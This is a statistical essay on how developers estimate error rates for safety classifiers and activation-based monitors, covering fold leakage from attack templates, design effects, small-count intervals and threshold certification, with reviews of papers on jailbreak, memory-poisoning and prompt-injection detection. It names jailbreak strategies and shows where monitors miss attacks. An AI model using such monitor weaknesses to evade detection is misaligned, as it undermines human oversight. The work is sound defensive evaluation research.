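Intervals from rerunning cross-validation on bootstrap samples contained the true value 67% of the time for logistic regression but only 22% of the time for decision trees. Roth attributes the low coverage for trees to their instability, but duplicated rows seem a more likely cause. With five ordinary folds, about 55% of the test rows in a bootstrap sample would have an identical copy in the training set. A decision tree can memorise those copies and classify the matching test rows almost perfectly. The method requires keeping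 copies in the same fold, which Roth doesn't mention.

Another reason for caution is that two versions of the Nadeau–Bengio correction have identical coverage in the study, 75.9% for logistic regression and 75.5% for trees. The study's explanation is that they share a variance estimate and their different multipliers cancel out. But intervals with the same standard error and different multipliers have different widths. Roth has released the code but not yet the raw results, so an outsider can't easily find the cause.

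### Choosing the winner on the test folds

An interval describes random error around an estimate, so it does not account for bias in the estimate. Suppose the team tries ten probe configurations, all with a true error rate of 3.5%, and their cross-validated error rates have a correlation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten will average about 1.0 point below the true rate. The team would typically report about 2.5% for a classifier no better than the other nine, and the error bar would not reflect this bias.

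Most of Roth's study measures biases of this sort. Each experiment runs a correct procedure and a flawed one on the same data and records the difference in AUC. Picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average and increased it on 92% of the data sets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045.

A separate experiment shows how some of these effects change with the number of rows:

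| Rows | Best configuration on test data | Best of ten seeds | Scaling features on all data | Copying rare cases before splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 | +0.002 | +0.177 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 | 0.000 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.001 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | 0.000 | not reported |

The last column matters for teams with few harmful prompts. A common remedy for imbalance is to duplicate the rarer class. If a team does this before making the folds, copies of the same prompt end up in both the training and test data. With a few hundred rows, this did more damage than any kind of selection in the table. Generating synthetic cases by interpolating between real ones was no safer.

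The selection figures need some discounting because the correct procedure chose one configuration at random, so part of the 0.040 gain is a real improvement from choosing a better model. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is noise at around 2,000 rows, falling to 10% at 10,000. This estimate assumes that differences between seeds are pure noise, and it uses the larger of two seed effects, 0.045. In another experiment, the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result for every seed. Roth doesn't explain why the two seed effects differ. Using 0.016 instead, noise would make up about 40% of the gain.

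Preprocessing mistakes mattered much less. Scaling, binning or compressing the features on the full data set changed the AUC by less than 0.005 in almost every test, and the larger changes were decreases. Steps that use the labels can have a larger effect. Selecting features on the full data set added only 0.001 on average when there were many more rows than features, but 0.018 on average across 49 data sets with more than one feature per ten rows. Some gains reached 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows. A probe with thousands of activations and 320 training prompts has far more features than rows, so choosing its layer or its activations outside the folds could inflate its AUC substantially.

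### Related cases count for less

All the variance formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent draws. But red-teamers often write many variants of one attack, and a classifier that misses one variant tends to miss the others.

Suppose the prompts come in groups of g, and the errors of two prompts in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

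1 + (g − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. It comes from adding up covariances, as in the 2004 theorem. Each error has variance σ² and covariance ρσ² with each of the g − 1 others in its group.

Suppose the 400 prompts come from 40 templates with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.2. At an overall error rate of 3.5%, this means that if the filter gets one variant wrong, it has about a 23% chance of getting any other variant of that template wrong. The design effect is 2.8, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.92 to 1.54 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 6.5%. The naive interval, which treats the prompts as independent, would contain the true error rate about 76% of the time, even for a single finished classifier tested on new prompts from the same kind of source.

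When groups differ in size, g is the average size of the group containing a randomly chosen prompt, so large groups count more. If one template supplies 100 prompts and the other 300 prompts are unrelated, g is about 26 and, with the same ρ, the design effect is about 6.

Random folds also add a bias, because variants of a test prompt help to train the classifier that scores it. Roth has little evidence on the size of that bias, since most public data sets no longer have the columns that identify related rows. In the one grouped data set tested, on advertising clicks, random folds gave an AUC 0.01 higher than folds that kept each advertisement's rows together. In 14 data sets with real timestamps, mixing past and future data gave an average gain of 0.023, after adjusting for the size of the training sets. Mixing gave no such gain in 92 data sets of currency prices, where past data should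 be of little use for predicting the future.

Grouped folds remove this bias, but the naive standard error is still too small. If the groups are equal in size, the team can compute the average error for each template and divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of templates. The overall error rate uses 40 template averages. If the 100 harmful prompts come from ten templates, the miss rate uses only ten, so the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96. This standard error still omits most of the effect of refitting.

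### How far the results carry over to probes

The studies agree that the naive interval is usually too narrow when cases are few relative to features, and that it improves as cases are added. They agree less on how much wider it should be, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to about 1.6 times. The most alarming coverage figure, 55%, is due in large part to how Roth measured it.

None of these experiments used a probe on a language model's activations. Roth's data sets have a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features, or about 100 rows per feature. A probe with 3,584 weights would instead have about 11 features per training prompt. The sparse simulation by Bates and colleagues is the closest match, since each fold's classifier had about 12 features per training case.

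The resemblance is only partial. In that simulation, four of the 1,000 features carried all the signal, and a slightly different training set could lead the algorithm to pick different ones. Activations are heavily correlated, and many of them usually carry some of the signal, so a linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights should change less when the training prompts change. A factor of 1.6 is probably pessimistic for such a probe. The problem could be just as bad for a lightly regularised probe, and the experiments give almost no guidance for a fine-tuned language model.

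Error rates also differ. Classifiers were wrong on 26% to 41% of cases in these simulations and on about 10% in the crop data. The team's miss rate is based on eight missed prompts, which is too few for the normal approximation to be reliable, regardless of the correlation between folds.

Anyone with a large labelled data set, such as the ones Wu and Wei built, could test the intervals directly with little compute. For each of 1,000 samples of 400 prompts, they would run 5-fold cross-validation, train a final probe, and score it on the separate test set of 36,000. At an error rate of 3.5%, this would measure each probe's true error to within about 0.1 percentage points and the coverage of each interval to within about one percentage point. Testing the naive interval would require fitting 6,000 logistic regressions on stored activations.

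## How published safety classifiers report cross-validated errors

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 show how developers of safety classifiers report error rates. They are not a representative sample, and some describe their own weaknesses in unusual detail.

Two of the papers study jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model ignore its rules. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) screens the messages medical students send to simulated patients. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise jailbreaks collected online.

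Two other papers cover classifiers that monitor AI agents. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) uses logs of an agent's tool calls to detect when a malicious instruction planted in the agent's memory has worked. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) trains probes to detect wrong tool calls.

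The remaining three also train probes. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangerous instructions to household robots, including ones that sound harmless, such as microwaving an egg. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tests whether probes can distinguish models fine-tuned on wrong answers from those fine-tuned on right ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim detect spam and dishonesty with very few positive examples.

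| Paper | Labelled data | Test design | Choices made on the same data | Error bar | Closest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2,021 prompts from 147 conversations | 5 folds | Feature extractors | Standard deviation over folds | Training procedure |
| Wang and colleagues | 600 instructions | 5 folds | Layer, best of 36 | Standard deviation over folds | Training procedure |
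| Leong | 2,520 agent sessions | 5 folds | None described | 95% bootstrap interval | Fold classifiers |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | 4,147 agent steps from 96 tasks | 5 grouped folds | None | 95% bootstrap interval over tasks | Fold classifiers |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 1,483 jailbreaks, 13,735 other prompts | 30 random splits | Order of two rewording steps | Standard deviation over splits | Training procedure |
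| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1 to 10 positive examples, up to 1,750 negative | 10 random splits | None in the main experiments | Spread over seeds | Training procedure |
| Zolfaghari | Up to 1,600 answers per model | 5 folds | Layer | Standard deviation over 3 seeds, for one model | None |

None of the papers states its target in these terms, so the last column gives the closest match for each error bar. A bootstrap that resamples finished predictions leaves the fold classifiers unchanged, so it can only describe uncertainty about their average error. A spread over folds or splits also includes differences between the trained classifiers, so it comes closer to describing uncertainty about the training procedure's average error. None of the error bars describes uncertainty about the deployed classifier's error.

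### Standard deviations over folds

Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.3% ± 1.35 points for logistic regression. The 1.35 is the standard deviation of the accuracies on the five folds, so it describes how much accuracy varies between folds of about 400 prompts. The average of the five folds varies less. Dividing 1.35 by √5 gives a fold-spread standard error of 0.60 points, and the naive standard error is 0.63 points.

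Readers who mistake the standard deviation after the ± for a standard error will think the estimate is less than half as precise as these formulas suggest. If they read the whole range as a confidence interval, its confidence level depends on the number of folds. If the fold results were independent and normally distributed, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation would be a 91% confidence interval with five folds and a 99% interval with ten.

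The paper presents its five folds as a check on each model's stability, but five folds are too few to show much about it. For folds of this size, independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and an estimate from only five folds would fall between 0.6 and 2.2 points nine times out of ten. All seven of the paper's classifiers are in that range, from 0.83 for a random forest to 1.68 for a decision tree, so these results are not good evidence that the random forest is more stable.

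Wang and colleagues also report standard deviations over folds. On their smallest Qwen model, the probe scores 86.2% ± 2.4 and a support vector machine, a more flexible classifier, scores 82.8% ± 3.3. The ranges overlap, but that doesn't settle which is better, because both classifiers were tested on the same 600 instructions. The comparison depends on the instructions that only one of them classified correctly. Suppose there were 60 of these, 40 that only the probe got right and 20 that only the support vector machine got right. The difference in accuracy would then have a naive standard error of 1.3 points and would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points, putting the same difference only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

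### Spread over seeds and splits

Hawkins and colleagues trained BERT 30 times, with a new random seed and split each time, and reported a miss rate of 1.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically falls from the average of the 30. Dividing it by √30 gives a standard error of 0.11 points, which is much too small because all the runs draw on the same prompts. If the splits were 80/20, the Nadeau–Bengio correction would give 0.32 points.

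A reader learns even less when only the seed changes. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one of the five models with three different seeds and found that the probe's AUC on a second set of questions had a standard deviation of 0.002. The questions were the same every time, so this figure doesn't measure how much the AUC would vary with other questions. In a control experiment in the same paper, the results for the three seeds are identical to four decimal places, so their standard deviation would be zero even though the experiment used a limited sample of questions.

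The ten seeds in Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments are more informative. Each seed reshuffles the data, so a probe that trains on three positive examples from a large pool will usually get a different three each time. The spread over seeds therefore approximates how much a team's results would vary if it had found different examples. The full spread is the relevant figure for a team with only one small set of examples, because it shows how far that team's probe could be from the average. Dividing the spread by √10 would show only how precisely the experiment measured the average.

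### Tuning on the reported folds

Wang and colleagues chose their probe's layer by running 5-fold cross-validation at every layer and keeping the one with the highest average accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model, this was layer 27 of 36. They report accuracy from the same kind of cross-validation on the same instructions, and acknowledge that the layer choice is not "fully nested".

Part of the winning layer's lead is probably luck, so its reported accuracy is biased upwards. If ten of the 36 layers were equally good, and their cross-validated accuracies had a correlation of 0.8, the best of the ten would overstate its true accuracy by about 1.0 point on average, compared with a naive standard error of 1.4 points. The same bias arises when a team chooses the penalty on large weights or the wording of a prompt using the same folds it reports accuracy on.

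A test set can have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues held out 11 conversations containing 281 prompts and note that the random forest did best, labelling 253 prompts correctly. Naive Bayes labelled 252 correctly, a fuzzy decision tree 251 and logistic regression 250. In cross-validation, logistic regression and naive Bayes had come first. The random forest's lead of one to three prompts is too small to justify preferring it.

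The remedy is to repeat the tuning inside each training set. For the team with 400 prompts and 36 layers to choose from, it works like this:

1. Set aside one fold of 80 prompts.
2. Run 4-fold cross-validation on the other 320 at each of the 36 layers, and pick the layer with the lowest error rate.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all 320 prompts and test it on the 80.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, and average the 400 held-out errors.
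5. Choose a layer once more by cross-validation on all 400 prompts, and train the probe for deployment there.

The first four steps fit 725 logistic regressions, which takes little compute on stored activations. The five rounds may pick different layers, which is fine because the estimate describes the whole procedure, including its choice of layer. If the chosen layers are scattered across the network, the team also learns that it can't tell the layers apart with its data.

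This procedure and the method by Bates and colleagues from an earlier section are both called nested cross-validation, and both run cross-validation inside each training set. This procedure uses the inner runs to choose a setting, and it gives an error rate without tuning bias but no error bar. The method by Bates and colleagues uses them to get an error bar, but it doesn't remove tuning bias unless the team also repeats the tuning within every inner training set.

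Sometimes the step that belongs inside the folds is harder to spot than a choice of layer. The classifiers of Nguyen and colleagues take as input four scores, for qualities such as professionalism and medical relevance, rather than the prompts themselves. The scores come from language models trained to imitate human raters. These models were trained on the same 147 conversations that were later split into folds, so a held-out prompt could have helped train the model that scored it.

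Logistic regression did worse on the 11 unseen conversations. Its miss rate rose from 10.0% to 14.8%, and its false-alarm rate from about 7% to 10%. But the rise in the miss rate could easily be due to chance, because the test set contains only 61 jailbreaks, of which the classifier missed nine. Even if the prompts were independent, the standard error of that miss rate would be 4.5 points.

The fall in AUC, from 0.967 to 0.876, looks more alarming but is largely a matter of calculation. The test figure matches the AUC that one gets from yes-or-no labels instead of scores, and the comparable figure from cross-validation is about 0.913. (The accuracies are not directly comparable either. The published rates imply that half the prompts in the folds were jailbreaks, against 22% in the test set.)

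A team can also avoid tuning bias by fixing every setting in advance. Bhandari and Lingthep always use the last layer and the same penalty, so their estimate has no tuning bias. But their probe may be worse than one they could have built with other settings, since the last layer was never the best in Wang and colleagues' layer sweeps.

Tyagi and Heimersheim fix their settings in the main experiments, and for one model they take the layer from an earlier study by other researchers. In an appendix, they choose the penalty by cross-validation on a separate, balanced pool of examples. They don't count this pool towards the one to ten positive examples, so those results require more labels than the headline number. They also average gains over only the five probe types with the highest AUC, which is a mild form of selection on results.

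A team with more data can set some aside for tuning. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) choose their thresholds on a validation set and use the test set only for the final evaluation. One of their benchmarks has 7,927 validation prompts and 8,154 test prompts. They use a single seed and report no error bars, although the accuracies of the five methods they compare on that benchmark differ by at most 0.6 points, and each accuracy has a naive standard error of about 0.25 points.

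### Near-copies in the training folds

Related prompts in safety data include red-teamers' variants of one attack, developers' paraphrases, and extra examples that developers ask a language model to write. If each template has ten variants and the team assigns prompts to five folds at random, then for any test prompt, about seven of the other nine variants will be in the training set. Even if prompts come only in pairs, the other prompt in a test prompt's pair will be in the training set 80% of the time.

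The classifier can then label many test prompts correctly by recognising the template. The resulting error rate is a fair estimate for other variants of templates the team already has, but it can be far too low for the new templates that attackers keep inventing.

Grouped folds keep all prompts from one family together, so the classifier is never tested on a family it trained on. Four papers compare the two ways of making folds, including *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect corrupted reasoning in language models.

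| Paper | What stays together | AUC with random folds | AUC with grouped folds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentences about the same object in the same place | 0.905 | 0.718 |
| Leong | Sessions with the same model and defence | 0.990 | 0.907 |
| Zolfaghari | Answers to the same question | 0.9997 or higher | Lower by at most 0.019 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap* | Variants of the same problem | Near 1 | Within 0.003 |

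Leong explains the drop from 0.990. The detector uses 19 features of each session, but the 2,520 sessions contain only 22 distinct combinations of feature values. Nearly every test session therefore has an exact match in the training data. A lookup table does as well as the random forest, and three different learning algorithms reach the same AUC to about fifteen digits. When Leong holds out whole combinations of feature values, accuracy falls to that of always guessing the more common class.

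For their grouped comparison, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 sentences about only 650 pairs of an object and a place, such as a fork and a microwave. They also made a control version by reassigning the labels among the pairs, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with physics. With random folds, the probe still reached an AUC of 0.735 on the control, which it could only have done by memorizing pairs from the training set.

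With grouped folds, the control scored 0.398, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is a side effect of balancing the data so that each object appears in roughly as many safe pairs as unsafe ones. When an unsafe pair with a fork goes into the test fold, the fork pairs that remain in training are slightly more often safe, which biases the classifier toward the wrong label. Wang and colleagues therefore compare their 0.718 with the control's 0.398 rather than with 0.5.

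Leakage had little effect in the two papers where the probe was almost perfect even without it. This makes sense because memorising templates adds little accuracy when the real signal is strong. The risk is greater for subtle kinds of harm, where the real signal is weak and memorised templates can account for much of the apparent accuracy.

Reworded examples also need to stay on the same side of the split as their originals. Hawkins and colleagues enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. If any of these rewordings were separated from their originals, the 1.7% miss rate partly measures how well the classifier remembers its training prompts.

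Tyagi and Heimersheim tested only on real messages, so the spam they generated with a language model could not make their estimates too optimistic. Their filter rejected only exact duplicates, and when they read the generated messages, they found some very similar ones. A filter like that would let many near-copies into a cross-validated data set.

### Choosing the groups

Grouped folds prevent leakage only between prompts whose relationship the team has recorded. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on security filters for language models, measures leakage as the gap between results from ordinary and grouped folds. It combines several kinds of relationship into one grouping, including clusters of near-duplicates, so if prompt A shares a template with B, and B is a near-copy of C, all three should go into the same fold. The report also warns that when a data set has no recorded families,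 every prompt is its own group and the two designs are identical. In that case, a gap of zero is not evidence that the data are free of leakage.

Grouping can also make the class balance uneven across folds. An earlier version of *Gate AI* used grouped folds that ignored the labels, so the share of harmful prompts varied between folds. The gap then reflected this imbalance as well as leakage. Stratified grouped folds largely remove the problem by keeping the class mix as even as the groups allow.

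Holding out broader groups makes the test harder. Hawkins and colleagues held out one jailbreak strategy at a time and trained on all the others. BERT missed none of the prompts that claim to unlock a privileged "sudo" mode, but it missed 8% of those that make an ethical appeal, compared with 1.7% of all prompts in the random splits. The paper gives no error bar for the 8%. If the test had included 25 such prompts, 8% would mean two misses, and the exact 95% interval would run from 1% to 26%.

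The strategy labels are also uncertain. People labelled only ten of the ethical appeals. Other classifiers, with accuracies a little above 80%, labelled the remaining jailbreaks, so some prompts using the held-out strategy probably stayed in the training data. The true miss rate for a new strategy may therefore be higher than 8%.

Leong's grouped folds keep each combination of model and defence together, but the same model still appears in training with other defences, and all groups share the same scenario templates. In a broader test, Leong held out each of the nine models entirely. The AUC was 1.000 for six of them, 0.750 for one, 0.083 for another and 0.000 for the last. An AUC of zero means that the detector ranked every failed attack on that model above every successful one. That model had obtained the attacker's address without the tool call that the detector relies on.

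A classifier can pass a grouped test and still fail on reworded inputs. The AUC of Zolfaghari's probes barely fell when the folds kept each question together, but it dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. The paper concludes that the probes depend on surface wording. However, for four of the five models, the same probes scored above 0.99 on a different set of exam questions, whose wording has even less in common with the training data. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, and something else about the paraphrase test may explain the drop.

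### Grouped errors and the missing covariance

Related prompts also make the error bar too narrow, through the design effect, and grouped folds don't fix that by themselves. Leong's detector missed 31 of about 1,900 successful attacks, or 1.6%, with a naive standard error of 0.3 points. But all 31 misses came from one of the 63 combinations of model and defence. A sample with a few different combinations might have left that one out or included another like it. Treating the combinations as the independent units gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the miss rate.

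Bhandari and Lingthep group steps by task for their intervals as well as their folds. They draw 96 tasks with replacement, keep all the steps of each task together, recalculate the AUC, and repeat this 10,000 times. The intervals reflect variation in which tasks the probes were tested on, but not in which tasks they were trained on, because the bootstrap never retrains a probe.

The choice of method can also change how many differences count as significant. The paper makes 72 comparisons between the probes and simpler measures of the model's uncertainty. Permutation tests, which randomly swap the two scores within whole tasks, give six significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. Simultaneous bootstrap intervals on the same predictions exclude zero in 22 cases. The paper reports both counts and doesn't treat the methods as interchangeable, which is sensible with only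 96 independent tasks.

Leakage can matter far more than the covariance, which has no unbiased estimator under the 2004 theorem. Leong's interval for the random folds runs from 0.987 to 0.993. In the hardest simulations by Bates and colleagues, a naive interval needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, which here would mean roughly 0.985 to 0.995. No plausible correction for covariance would widen the interval enough to include the grouped estimate of 0.907, because leakage biased the random-fold estimate itself.

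Grouping changed the AUC in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* by at most 0.003, so the covariance from shared training data could be at least as important as grouping there. The paper reports a mean and standard deviation over the grouped folds, at the best layer for each model. The standard deviation doesn't account for that covariance or for the choice of layer.

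## False-alarm budgets, rare errors and real traffic

Most of the papers in the previous section report an accuracy or an AUC, but an operator runs a safety classifier at a single threshold. The operator usually starts with a false-alarm budget, the largest share of harmless cases that the classifier may flag, and then looks for the threshold that catches the most harm within that budget. Good classifiers on tight budgets make few errors of either kind, so their error rates come from small counts. In the running example, the classifiers flag 6 of 300 benign prompts and miss 8 of 100 harmful ones.

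### Intervals for small counts

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, works badly for such small counts. Two misses in 100 give an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. Zero misses give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the classifier never misses.

The fault lies in computing the standard error at the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead tries out every possible true rate, computes the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observation. For 8 misses in 100, a true rate of 15.0% has a standard error of 3.57 points, so the observed 8% is 1.96 standard errors below it. A true rate of 4.1% has a standard error of only 1.98 points, and 8% is 1.96 of those above it. The interval therefore runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, further above 8% than below it. For x errors in n cases, with z = 1.96,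 the formula is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)/(n + z²)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true miss rate at which 8 or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the true miss rate at which 8 or more would have a 2.5% chance.

| Result | Symmetric interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 misses in 100 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
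| 6 false alarms in 300 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 0 misses in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

When there are no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is simpler to calculate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no misses in 100 cases, the team could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3.0%. The table gives 3.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of being wrong at each end, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n.

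Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated these intervals for text classifiers. With fewer than 50 cases and a high success rate, the symmetric interval sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%, and Clopper-Pearson's never fell below 95%, though its intervals were slightly wider. Anglin also reports that estimating a detection rate of 90% to within 5 points either way takes 145 harmful examples, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes 562. These counts include only harmful examples, so a team whose data are one quarter harmful needs four times as many examples in total.

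### What "exact" leaves out

The Clopper-Pearson interval is called exact only because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation. Both intervals assume that n predictions are independent and equally likely to be wrong, as when one finished classifier labels n new prompts. Cross-validated errors don't meet this assumption, for the reasons behind the 2004 theorem.

If the covariances inflate the variance by some factor, a rough correction is to divide n by that factor. If they double the variance, the 100 harmful prompts count as 50, and the Wilson interval for the miss rate widens to 3.2%–18.8%. But the team can't learn the true factor from its errors, so this calculation only shows how much a given amount of covariance would widen the interval.

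The bound after zero errors is also too optimistic when errors are correlated. As an extreme case, suppose half of all training sets produce classifiers that never miss a harmful prompt, and the other half produce classifiers that miss 8% of them, so the average miss rate is 4%. If all five fold classifiers are always of the same kind, the team will see no misses in 100 harmful prompts at least half the time, and will wrongly conclude that the average is below 3%. If errors were independent, with a constant miss rate of 4%, this would happen only 1.7% of the time.

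Related prompts widen these intervals too, even with grouped folds. Anglin replaces n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, reduced further to account for having few groups. If the 100 harmful prompts come from ten templates with a design effect of 2.8, they count as 36 independent prompts. Multiplying by (1.96/2.26)², where 2.26 is the Student's t multiplier for ten groups, lowers that to 27. The interval for the 8% miss rate then runs from 2.3% to 24%. In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the reduction for few groups raised the coverage of a similar interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

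### How many harmless cases certify a threshold

A team that still has to choose a threshold can use harmless prompts to find one that keeps the false-alarm rate within budget with 95% confidence. The simplest rule is to run the finished classifier on m harmless prompts it wasn't trained on and set the threshold at the highest score.

Let α be the budget, and consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless prompts would exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all m prompts happen to score below that point. For independent prompts, the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring it to be at most 5% gives

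m ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The team's 300 benign prompts are just enough to certify a threshold for a 1% false-alarm budget. A 0.1% budget would need about ten times as many. The team can use all 300 only if none of them were used to train the classifier. An 80/20 hold-out leaves 60 benign prompts, barely enough for a 5% budget, and a 50/50 hold-out leaves 150, enough for 2%.

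Cross-validation doesn't get around this limit. It gives all 300 benign prompts a held-out score, but those scores come from five different classifiers, and the deployed classifier is a sixth. A score of 0.7 from one may correspond to 0.6 from another. When the budget allows only one or two alarms in a few hundred prompts, a small shift in scale can determine whether the deployed classifier stays within it.

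A larger sample also lets the team choose a less extreme threshold. With 300 fresh benign prompts and a 5% budget, it could set the threshold at the ninth-highest score, so that eight of the 300 (2.7%) would raise an alarm. The observed rate has to be this far below 5% for the team to have 95% confidence that the true rate is within budget. With 60 prompts, the team would have to use the highest score, and one benign prompt with an unusually high score could push the threshold so high that the classifier caught very little. Certifying the threshold doesn't prevent this, because it limits only false alarms.

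### High AUC, nothing caught

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this rule to monitors that read a language model's activations. The audit covers four benchmarks. The first concerns high-stakes requests, and the second concerns whether a Llama model is about to refuse. In the third, AgentDojo, an AI agent reads a tool result with a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, tests agents that operate a web browser.

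The table shows the monitors that combine activations with visible text, plus a second AgentDojo monitor that averages activations over the whole request.

| Benchmark | AUC | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 69 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
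| Refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.80 | 100 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.92 | 100 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.87 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The averaged-activation monitor has an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. The AUC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts by the agent, whereas each case groups ten attempts. No attempt in the test set, safe or unsafe, scored above the threshold. The exact interval for 0 out of 38 extends to 9.3%, so a rerun would probably catch very few, even with luck. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases and therefore labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient.

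An AUC can be high when detection is this poor because it compares harmful cases with all the harmless ones, while detection at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUC is 0.92, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 8% misses every harmful case. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%.

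The other AgentDojo monitors exceeded their false-alarm budget. At the 10% setting, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). The exact interval for 15 in 75 is 11.7% to 30.8%, which excludes 10%. The rule had put the activation monitor's false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases had been independent draws from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%.

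Gao attributes the overshoot to a difference between the two sets of cases, which came from different user tasks. Dependence between cases may also have contributed. AgentDojo pairs user tasks with planted instructions, so many cases share a task, and 100 of them probably provide less information than 100 independent ones. False alarms also clustered by application. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms were in tasks on the messaging service Slack, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

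ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, so its false-alarm rate is zero. Gao sensibly records this as an abstention rather than a perfect score.

### Alarms per task

A long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n harmless steps has a false-alarm rate p, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in the task is

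1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent, the team's rate of 2% per prompt gives a harmless conversation of ten prompts an 18% chance of at least one alarm. At 5% per step, the chance is 40% after ten steps and 64% after twenty. The rate per prompt doesn't determine the rate per conversation, because alarms in the same conversation may be dependent. At 2% per prompt, the rate for ten prompts can range from 2%, if the same conversations set off the alarm at every prompt, to 20%, if no conversation has more than one alarm.

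If an operator responds to an alarm by cutting off the whole conversation or sending it to a human reviewer, the false-alarm budget should apply to conversations. To certify that budget, the team takes the highest score in each harmless conversation and counts conversations instead of prompts. If its 300 benign prompts came from 30 conversations, the team could certify a 10% budget but not a 5% one. If alarms were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of ten-prompt conversations would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per prompt.

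Detection rates also depend on the unit being scored, because an attack that takes several steps gives the monitor several chances to catch it. The AgentDojo results count a case as caught if the monitor flags any unsafe attempt among the case's ten. When Gao evaluated each attempt as a separate single-attempt policy, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%. Some of that range must be chance, because the one single-attempt policy with published counts had only 14 unsafe cases.

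### Zero false alarms against a 0.1% limit

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) gives exact 95% Clopper-Pearson bounds when no errors are observed, which is still unusual for safety classifiers. Its detector, which covers both text and images, compares a prompt's activations with those of known attacks and known harmless inputs, and scores the prompt by the share of attacks among its nearest neighbours. For one model, the detector raised no false alarms on harmless images, and the paper reports such zeros with these bounds.

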